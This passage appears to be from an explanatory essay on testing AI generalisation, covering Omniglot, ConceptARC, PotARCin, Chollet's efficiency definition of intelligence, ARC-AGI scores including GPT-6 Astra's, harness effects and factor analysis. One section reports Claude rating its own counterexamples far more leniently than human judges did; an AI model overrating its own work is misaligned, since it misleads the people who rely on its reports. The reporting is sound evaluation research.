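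A real table would need far more than four models, because almost any pattern could appear by chance with so few. All the correlations would probably be positive, since larger models tend to do better on most tests, but comparing the rows would still be informative.

### One learner, five tasks

The best-known attempt to test one learner in several ways used handwritten characters. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) explains the idea using both these characters and an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle. Someone who has seen a single example of either can recognise another, draw one, pick out its parts and invent something similar.

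Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, built a model that could do all of this for characters. It represents each character as a short program for drawing it, made of pen strokes, pieces of strokes and the relations between them. The model first learned how people write, using images of characters from 30 alphabets and recordings of the pen's movements. The researchers then tested it on alphabets it had never seen, giving it only images.

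In the classification task, the model had to match one new character to another copy of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 13.5% for a standard neural network. For the other four tasks, judges tried to tell the model's work from people's. A judge who can't tell them apart will be right about half the time.

| Task | Judges' accuracy |
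|---|---|
| Drawing new examples of a character | 52% |
| Redrawing a character stroke by stroke, on video | 59% |
| Inventing a character for an unfamiliar alphabet | 49% |
| Inventing a character with no alphabet given | 51% |

The researchers also disabled parts of the model to see which ones it depended on. When they allowed it only one stroke per character, so that it couldn't build characters from parts, its classification error rate rose to 14.0% and judges identified its new examples 65% of the time. This one change made the model worse at both tasks. That is good evidence, of a kind test scores alone can't provide, that the model used the same knowledge for both.

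This is one of the strongest cases anyone has made that a system's grasp of a concept carries over between tasks. It is not evidence of general intelligence, because the researchers designed the model around how people draw, and it could only handle characters.

Three years later, *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed what others had done with the characters. Many researchers had taken up the classification task, but no one had tried all five tasks with a new algorithm. Many had also made classification easier by mixing characters from different alphabets or by training on more characters. Prototypical networks, a popular method, had an error rate of 4.0% on an easier version and 13.7% on the original. With only five alphabets to learn from, their error rate rose to about 30%, while the 2015 model's stayed at about 4%.

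Some programs that drew new examples varied a character so much that it became a different one, and others hardly varied it at all. Researchers have continued to use the characters for one task at a time. For example, Boutin and colleagues' 2022 comparison of drawings tested only generation. Researchers have since applied the idea of testing one concept in several ways to other material, including the definitions and examples in Mancoridis and colleagues' benchmark and the coloured-grid puzzles.

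### Right answers from unintended rules

These puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) made simpler puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, so a solver has to apply the concept in many settings. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell (2023) concluded from such puzzles that a large gap remained between people and the best AI systems.

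By 2025 the gap in scores had closed, at least when the models received the grids as text. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models all 480 test grids, with a number for each colour. OpenAI's o3 got 76% right, compared with 73% for people, who had seen the puzzles as pictures.

The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer and sorted the rules by hand. Some used the concept the puzzle was meant to test. Others fitted every example but relied on an unintended pattern, and the rest didn't fit the examples. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer, but its rule was to find the numbers that occur least often and return the second smallest, which has nothing to do with being in the middle.

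The table covers only correct answers. The models could run Python code.

| Solver | Answers correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Wrong rule | Missing or unclear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

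About 27% of o3's correct answers therefore came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Excluding the rules that the researchers couldn't classify raises the human figure to 9%, still a third of o3's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people saw the puzzles as pictures and couldn't have used the numbers as a shortcut. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take the same shortcuts if they saw the puzzles as numbers, but nobody has tested this.

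An unintended rule is less likely to work on the next grid, though it isn't a mistake in itself. Based on the published percentages, o3's answer was right about 96% of the time when it gave the intended rule, and about 55% of the time when it gave an unintended one that fitted the examples. Gemini's figures are almost the same. Part of the difference may be because harder puzzles lead to both unintended rules and wrong answers.

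A model's stated rule may also differ from the way it found the answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rules matched the answers in more than 90% of cases, including wrong answers, which makes it less likely that the models invented the rules afterwards. But the rules were not very stable. When the researchers ran a subset of the puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same category every time for only 54% to 56% of the puzzles.

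With pictures instead of text, the scores understated how often the models found the rule, rather than overstating it. o3 gave the right answer for only 29% of the grids but stated the intended rule for 40%, and Gemini gave the right answer for 6% and the intended rule for 24%. Even when the models had found the rule, they often got the answer wrong because they misread the size of a grid or put an object slightly in the wrong place.

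### Using one rule in five ways

*PotARCin* tests whether a model can use a rule in other ways once it has seen the examples. The model has to write a program for the rule, judge whether five before-and-after pairs follow it, produce a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. The table shows the results for 400 public ARC puzzles.

| Model | Ordinary puzzle | All five other tasks | Expected if the five were unrelated |
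|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% |

Some of the drop is expected because passing five tests is harder than passing one. The last column shows the product of each model's five separate success rates, which is how often it would pass all five if success on each task were unrelated to success on the others. Every model did better than that, so success on one task is associated with success on the others. This could be because the models apply the same understanding of the rule across tasks, but it would also happen if some puzzles were easier in every format.

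The ordinary score poorly predicted some of the differences between models on the other tasks. Kimi had the lowest ordinary score of the five models, yet it passed all five other tasks almost twice as often as MiniMax. Claude and Gemini scored nearly the same on the ordinary puzzles but were about 21 percentage points apart on the other tasks.

Mancoridis and colleagues found that models failed to produce a valid example 40% of the time after giving a correct definition. The closest equivalent here is failing to produce a valid pair after writing a program that gets the puzzle's own examples and test grid right. In the pooled published counts for all five models, this happened 16% of the time. In more than a third of those failures, the model's own program agreed with the rejected pair. In those cases, the program may also have been slightly wrong, or the pair may have broken another condition,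 such as the ban on copying an example.

Plain unreliability can also look like a failure to carry over. The researchers took 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks and tested it again. Trying each of the five tasks once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and trying a single task five times did so in 20.2%. Repeating one task would therefore have exposed most of the failures. Without the task of producing a new pair, the difference almost disappeared (15.0% against 14.4%).

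On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, the models passed all five tasks 1% to 8% of the time. The researchers kept a puzzle only if at least one colleague could solve it in the ordinary way. They did not test people on the other five tasks, so nobody knows how far people's success would carry over.

Testers can also learn a lot from more questions in the same format. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles on the 16 concepts, each with ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open models they tested, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It solved 63% of the grids on average, and if its chance had been the same on every grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles. It seems to have had a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial or error-prone one for many others.

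The researchers also compared the model's internal activity after it had read the examples for each puzzle. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or removing objects, tended to produce similar activity. A puzzle's activity was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. When puzzles were matched by concept instead, the figure was only 64.5%. A single score for "inside and outside" may average over skills that the model handles separately. The researchers have not shown that the model relies on these groupings to solve the puzzles.

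### Word senses and counterexamples

Two tests from 2026 ask for examples in other forms. One, by Zubillaga and colleagues, asks models to write sentences. In English, its ranking of the models closely matched that of an older test of word meaning, but the match was weaker in Spanish (a correlation of 0.77) and Basque (0.66). The models scored only 50% to 57% on the Basque version of the older test, where chance is 50%, so that test's Basque ranking was partly noise.

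In English, the researchers also had the models define each word from a dictionary's example sentence instead of one the models had written. The resulting ranking of models matched the older test almost as well (0.91 compared with 0.93), so having the models write their own examples did little to improve the match. On a harder set of word senses, most models scored somewhat higher with their own sentences than with the dictionary's. Their sentences may have given clearer clues to the meaning or repeated parts of the definition.

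By Campbell and Fiske's standard, even the close match in English is weak evidence, because the two tests share a scoring method and measure only one ability. A test of another ability, scored the same way, might have produced a similar ranking.

*The Counterexample Game* asks for examples that show a definition to be wrong. For the definition "A game is an activity done for fun", Claude Opus 4.5 described a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. All five human judges accepted this, because poker is still a game. On average, though, the judges accepted 32% of a sample of 60 of its counterexamples. When Claude judged the same sample, it accepted 60%.

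In 96 of the 108 disagreements between Claude and a person, Claude accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. In one case, Claude described children playing make-believe without fixed rules as a counterexample to a definition of a game. Four of the five people said that this wasn't a game, but Claude appealed to psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage to argue that it was.

Claude may have been too generous to its own work, but people agreed with one another only slightly more often than they agreed with Claude (68% of the time on average, compared with 64%). One definition of accusing someone was "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three people accepted the counterexample, one rejected it, and one found the definition ambiguous. A tester who relied on a single judge, human or machine,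 could get quite a different result with another judge.

The models were better at finding the first flaw in a definition than at finding later ones. Claude, judging leniently, rated 69% of its own first counterexamples valid, but only 17% to 30% of those from the sixth round on. Some decline is expected if the definitions improve, because better definitions are harder to attack. But in longer runs with three other models, many of the repairs just added special cases. The definitions grew from 11 words to an average of 95, while their accuracy, also rated by Claude, stopped improving after the second round.

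### Does the model lack the ability, or is the format too hard?

Psychologists distinguish between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A child who understands a story may still fail a test about it because the questions are confusing. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that the same distinction applies to machines. A difference in scores between a person and a machine shows a difference in ability only if the test puts comparable limits on both.

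In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank report a similar effect in language models. They tested the same abilities in more and less demanding ways, such as asking a model to produce an answer or only to choose between options. Models scored lower on the more demanding versions, and the gap was larger for smaller models and those with less training data. Writing an example is usually more demanding than recognising one, so an example-generation test may exaggerate the difference in knowledge between small and large models.

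The ConceptARC results contain several cases of this. Beger and colleagues first counted an answer as correct only if it was in the requested format. When they also accepted correct grids in other formats, such as with commas between the rows, Claude Sonnet 4's score without tools rose from 60% to 73%, an increase that had nothing to do with abstract reasoning.

The size of the answer seems to matter too. o3 did better than people on puzzles about counting (80% against 61%), where the answer is often a single row or column. It did much worse on puzzles about cleaning up a pattern (47% against 89%), where the solver has to reproduce nearly the whole grid. o3 may be bad at telling a pattern from noise, or it may just make mistakes when copying large grids. A tester could check by giving it grids of the same size to copy unchanged. If it made as many errors on those, its failures at cleaning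 up would be weak evidence that it couldn't recognise a pattern.

Another approach is to make the format easier and keep the concept the same. When the puzzles were shown as pictures, o3's accuracy rose from 6% to 29% if it could run Python code, probably because it used image-processing software to read the grids. This suggests that o3 failed partly because it had trouble seeing the puzzles. If its accuracy hadn't changed, a missing ability would have been a more likely explanation.

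*PotARCin* requires models to define a rule by writing a program, but difficulty writing working code explains only a small share of their failures. Only 4% of the failed programs wouldn't load, and another 12% failed only by crashing. The other 84% ran and produced at least one wrong grid, though some of these may contain programming mistakes.

A familiar format can also make a model look better than it is. Beger and colleagues replaced the digits 0 to 9 in the ordinary ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "&", which leaves every rule unchanged. GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65%. They suspect that training on such puzzles had made it rely too much on the digits. The symbols may also be harder for a model to read. The same copying test would help here, because their explanation would be more convincing if GPT-5.2 could copy grids of symbols as accurately as grids of digits.

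These checks can't establish which of a task's demands are part of the concept. If a model writes valid haiku only when it has a program to count the syllables, it may know the form but be unable to count. Its failure without the program is due to the task's format if testers claim that the model knows what a haiku is, but it shows a missing ability if they claim that the model understands how words sound. Testers need to decide which claim they are making before they see the results, because otherwise they can blame the format for any failure they don't like.

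## Can a test measure adaptation to unfamiliar problems directly?

A test can measure adaptation directly by giving a system problems that are new both to it and to its developers, and measuring how much experience it needs to solve them. The best-known attempt is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games that grew out of a 2019 paper by François Chollet. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the third version and needed fewer moves than people on most levels. This is strong evidence that Astra can adapt to games of this kind, but weaker evidence of general intelligence, because the games share one narrow format and the score doesn't account for what the model learned before the test.

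### How developers can buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task is not by itself evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase a system's skill by building in knowledge of the task or by giving the system enough training data. Either way, the system gets better at the task without getting better at handling anything new.

Chess programs can rely on built-in knowledge. In the 1970s, many researchers expected that playing chess well would require general abilities such as planning and learning. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world's best player in 1997 by searching through possible moves. Neither the program nor what its makers had learned was much use beyond similar board games.

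OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, is an example of skill gained from large amounts of training data. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days reliable ways to win. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

In the extreme case, a system could store a huge number of game situations with a good move for each, and respond to a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. Chollet points out that with unlimited data, such a system could master any video game. It closely resembles Block's conversation machine, but it can also handle situations that differ slightly from those it has stored.

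People infer intelligence from skill at chess, and they are usually right when the player is human. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it. As with exams, the inference assumes that the skill was acquired this way, which may not be true of a machine.

### New to the system or new to its developers?

Generalisation is success on items or tasks that differ from those a system was trained on or prepared for. Chollet distinguishes four levels.

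| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that its developer has fully worked out | A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | A program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide field | A robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
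| Extreme | New tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People |

Most tests of machine learning check only for local generalisation. A test of general intelligence has to check for broader generalisation, and Chollet adds that its tasks must be new to the developers too. If the developers know what kind of question is coming, they can work out a method and build it into the system. They have then done the adapting, even if the system has never seen the questions.

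Chollet uses the term *developer-aware generalisation* for success on tasks that are new to both the AI system and its developers. This is stricter than keeping the questions secret, because developers who know that a secret test is about haiku can still train for it.

### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and how much generalisation the task requires. The formal version measures information by the length of computer programs. *H(x)* is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*, and *H(x|y)* is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* given *y* as input.

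Let *S* be the shortest program that does a task well enough, *R* the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and *I* the system before training. The formula has three main parts.

- **Built-in knowledge:** *P = (H(S) − H(S|I)) / H(S)*. This is the share of the solution that the system already contains.
- **Experience:** *E = Σ (H(S|I_t) − H(S|I_t, d_t)) / H(S)*. At each step *t*, the system is in state *I_t* and receives data *d_t*. Only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system counts. A slow learner accumulates more experience because it needs to receive the same information repeatedly.
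- **Generalisation difficulty:** *G = H(S|R, I) / H(S)*. This is the share of the solution that is still missing when *R* and the initial system are both available. (Chollet's verbal definition describes it as the share that they explain, but the formula gives the share that they don't.)

The intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is then

*average over tasks of [ v × s × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E) ]*

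Here *s* is the level of skill required, *v* is the value the tester places on it, and *p(C)* is the probability of a course of training *C*. The sum covers only courses after which the system reaches the required skill, so a learner that often fails gets a lower score.

Suppose two learners always reach the required skill on a task where *G* = 0.5 and *v × s* = 1, and both start with *P* = 0.2. The faster learner needs experience of 0.8 and scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The slower one needs 1.8 and scores 0.25. If a developer had built the whole solution into a third system, its *G* and its score would both be 0, however well it performed.

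No program can calculate *H* in every case, so nobody can apply the formula directly to a real system. The formula works better as a guide to designing tests. Testers should choose tasks that require a lot of generalisation, limit practice, and compare systems that start with similar knowledge.

Chollet doesn't present efficiency at acquiring skills as the only correct definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to such efficiency. It accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence, and a test of adaptation requires only that weaker claim.

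The definition also depends on which tasks the tester includes. Chollet rejects a single scale for all possible tasks, since people are specialised too. For example, they are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. "General" intelligence in this sense means ability across the range of tasks that people can learn.

### Puzzles with one right answer

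Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, contains the coloured-grid puzzles that several of the studies above used. It had 400 practice puzzles, 400 public test puzzles and 200 secret ones, with an average of 3.3 example pairs per puzzle. Given a new starting grid, the solver has to build the whole answer grid, including working out its size. The answer can be up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours.

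These puzzles are an unusual kind of example-generation test because the starting grid allows only one correct new example. A program can check an answer by comparing it with the correct grid, and a solver is very unlikely to guess that grid by luck. But as the ConceptARC results showed, a solver can still reach the right grid by an unintended rule.

To keep the comparison with people fair, the puzzles use only ideas that some psychologists think people have from birth, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. They contain no words or pictures of real things. People made most of the puzzles by hand, because developers could have worked out how a puzzle-writing program operated.

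Chollet acknowledged that nobody had measured how much generalisation ARC's puzzles required, or shown that scores predicted anything outside the test. He also acknowledged that the puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts, in which case his hopes for ARC could prove as mistaken as the earlier hopes for chess.

Progress was slow at first. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by searching through combinations of handwritten operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the test's third version. The 2024 competition reached 53.5%, helped by systems that kept training during the test. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet described this as an ability to adapt that no earlier GPT model had shown (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the practice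 puzzles, as the rules allow.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format, but its puzzles take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams scored 24% in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25%, and that three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

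### Do the puzzles need a general system?

Some very narrow systems do moderately well on these puzzles.

- Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small neural network from scratch in an hour and a half. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles in the first version and 7% in the second.
- The small network in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) scored 50.0% and 8.3%, with two attempts per puzzle.
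- Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network at all. Their program searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, and it scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $0.000035 each.

The two small networks can't hold a conversation or write a haiku, so solving half of ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require broad ability. Yet they fit Chollet's definition well in one way, since Vakde's network learned from about a thousand puzzles, while a language model learns from a large part of the internet. A system can acquire skills efficiently within one small field and be useless outside it, and a test confined to that field can't distinguish it from a more general system.

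The new puzzles may also require less adaptation than they seem to. Vakde says that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the practice puzzles. But all three systems scored below 15% on ARC-AGI-2, so these results don't show that a narrow system could reach 90%.

The systems that come close to 90% combine a general-purpose language model with a lot of engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one built on an open Chinese model. For each puzzle, several copies of the model separately write and test programs, and another copy inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder credits to many design and training choices rather than any single one. The score therefore reflects the whole system, including the work people did to prepare it for these puzzles.

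Accuracy also leaves out the efficiency that Chollet set out to measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC solvers, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

Large companies can also spend money to improve a model's skill at the puzzles in a less visible way. They can ask a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the correct solutions. After training on millions of these, a secret puzzle may hardly be new to the model. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark's makers believe this happened with both earlier versions, intentionally or not.

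Their published evidence is a line of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of digits with no mention of ARC, yet it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC uses. This suggests that its training data contained a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that material raised its score.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The player receives no instructions and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

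In 2019 Chollet called the puzzles too limited because solving real problems often means forming a guess, testing it and trying again. The games require this, and they also let testers measure experience, since the player learns something about the game from every action.

There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. Half of the hidden games are for testing companies' models and half are for the competition. To check that two games were different enough, the makers looked for one program that could solve both. If that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. This check is a practical version of the measure of shared information in Chollet's formula. The makers also rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts, apart from some easy opening levels.

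The score for a level compares the number of actions the model used, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

*level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)*

A model that uses twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that uses ten times as many would get 1%. (The equation in the launch paper squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but its text gives a maximum of 115%. *Schema* (2026), which tests a system on the public games, also writes the formula as shown here.)

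Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first to 5 for the last. A model that completed only the first three, using twice the baseline number of actions on each, would score (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 × 25% = 10%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so high efficiency on early levels can't make up for failing later ones.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the makers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level. So the claim that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who didn't.

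### From under 1% to 99.9%

Scores rose very quickly in 2026. The table shows results on the hidden games that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models.

| Date | Model | Score with the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a second score for Astra, 99.9%, with a harness that preserves the model's private reasoning between moves.

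OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had raised the issue in July, explaining that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and its short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

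OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

ARC Prize had a good reason to keep the harness simple. A harness can contain its designers' ideas about how to win, and the score then partly measures those ideas. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a more elaborate harness using three of the public games. On one game the researchers hadn't seen, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another, the model scored 0% with or without it.

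OpenAI's settings are different, because they give the model a better memory but no hints about the games. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted such settings if the company didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3, all its customers can use them, and testers report them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses. It still thinks that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard one, where the model has to decide what to write down for later.

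The 99.9% figure seems fairer for a comparison with people. The human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and a person who forgot it after every move would also play badly. The 62.7% figure is better for measuring progress since March, because the earlier models also had to work without their past reasoning. The improvement over those six months was very large even by that measure.

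The harness mattered more than how much reasoning Astra was set to do.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the top row, reasoning was set to "none", so there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose by more than 60 points. Better handling of long histories may therefore account for much of the difference.

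These results also make low scores harder to interpret. Part of the reason GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in July was that it kept losing its earlier reasoning, but a reader could have taken the score as proof that it was very bad at learning new games.

### Does Astra's score show general intelligence?

There is a strong case that Astra adapted to unfamiliar problems. It faced hidden games with no instructions, and the games were deliberately unlike the public ones. According to ARC Prize (2026), one prize-winning competitor found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones. With maximum reasoning and its memory preserved, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions on average. The baseline covers only people who completed the level, so Astra was outperforming the more successful players.

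ARC Prize had expected people to keep outperforming AI on this measure even after AI could finish the games. A system that won by trying everything would have used far more actions than a person. Astra's notes also suggest that it figured out how the games worked. It invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of actions and the steps of its plans.

Neither a stored list of answers nor a simple program for a single game can explain this result. The result is much better evidence of adaptation than a correct haiku or payoff table, because the model had to learn the rules during the test.

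ARC Prize nevertheless does not claim that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have fixed rules and clear goals, while many real problems have neither. Someone who learns games quickly may still be slow to learn how to run a business or comfort a friend.

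The score also covers only part of Chollet's formula. Counting actions measures experience during the game, but not the knowledge a model brings to it. Chollet wrote in 2019 that testers shouldn't use such a test to compare people with systems that have more built-in knowledge. A language model has read more about games than any person could. But the formula counts only knowledge that helps with the task, and the makers tried to avoid similarities with existing games. Many of the human players had presumably also played video games before.

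A model can also think for a long time before each move without losing points. The people had about 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each one they finished, so trying something was often quicker than thinking it through. This difference may explain some of Astra's advantage. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game plus the bonus. Most of the money paid to people was for their time, but the comparison shows that Astra is not yet more efficient by every measure.

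People outside OpenAI can't easily tell how new the games were to Astra. ARC Prize's report doesn't say whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar games. ARC Prize released three sample games in July 2025, so the format had been public for more than a year by September. Hidden games also have a small risk of leaking, because the test sends them to the companies' servers. Training on thousands of imitation games could make a model faster at learning this kind of game without making it faster at learning anything else.

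The competition shows how much preparation can raise a score. Designers build their entries for these games, and the entries run on limited hardware without internet access. Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Frieder's system, whose agents test guesses about a game's rules and save the confirmed ones in files, scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. That is higher than Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness, although the competition uses different hidden games. Few people would conclude that Frieder's system is more generally intelligent than Astra.

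Evidence from outside the games would help settle the question. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the earlier versions had predictive power, because scores on them began to rise when reasoning models appeared, and these models later proved useful for programming. But scores on many other benchmarks rose in the same period. Chollet's original standard was a measured relationship between test scores and success at a range of real tasks. Measuring it would require results from many systems.

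*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind for Astra. It tested the model on tasks that involve acting in a physical or simulated world and found a clear leap in ability. With a well-designed harness and enough attempts, the model came close to saturating many of the separate benchmarks. It still had difficulty transferring skills from one task to another, which is the ability a claim of general intelligence most depends on.

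Chollet (2019) suggests a way to stop developers from preparing for a well-known test format. An outside examiner would take a game that a system has already mastered and secretly design variants with different rules, not just new levels. The score would be how much experience the system needed to master each variant. Repeating this with many different games would test adaptation over a much wider range than ARC-AGI-3 does, but someone would have to keep inventing variants that developers hadn't anticipated.

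## Do scores on many tests point to one general ability?

Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) described each of 179 models by a single number, which predicted most of the variation in scores on benchmarks with many results. This doesn't establish that a single general ability produces the scores, because they can also rise together when models get larger or train on more data, or when developers put more work into the same popular skills.

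### How to find a general factor

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for human intelligence in 1904. To look for one in AI, researchers start with a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Slant rhymes | Game theory | Grid puzzles |
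|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| E | 70 | 80 | 80 |

The rhyme and game scores correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.6 with the puzzle scores. A test's loading is its correlation with a factor. If one factor accounts for all three correlations, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. The square of the rhyme loading is then the product of the two correlations that involve rhymes, divided by the one that doesn't.

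- **Rhymes:** 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 0.80, so the loading is 0.89.
- **Games:** 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 0.80, so the loading is 0.89.
- **Puzzles:** 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.45, so the loading is 0.67.

A squared loading is the share of a test's variation that is associated with the factor. The average here is high, at 68%, but three tests can't show whether a single factor is the right explanation. Three tests give only three correlations, and a researcher can nearly always find three loadings that match them exactly. Four tests give six correlations but only four loadings, so a single factor might not fit them.

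With more tests, a computer looks for the loadings that fit best, and it can allow for several factors:

*B = LF + E*

Here *B* contains every model's score on every test, *L* the loadings, *F* each model's standing on each factor, and *E* whatever the factors don't explain, including measurement error. If one factor has high loadings on every test, researchers call it a general factor.

### Correlation without a common ability

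Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, argued in 1916 that tests can correlate in this way even if no general factor exists. Suppose models have seven skills that vary independently, and each test draws equally on five of them.

| Test | Skills it uses |
|---|---|
| Slant rhymes | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Game theory | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| Grid puzzles | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 |

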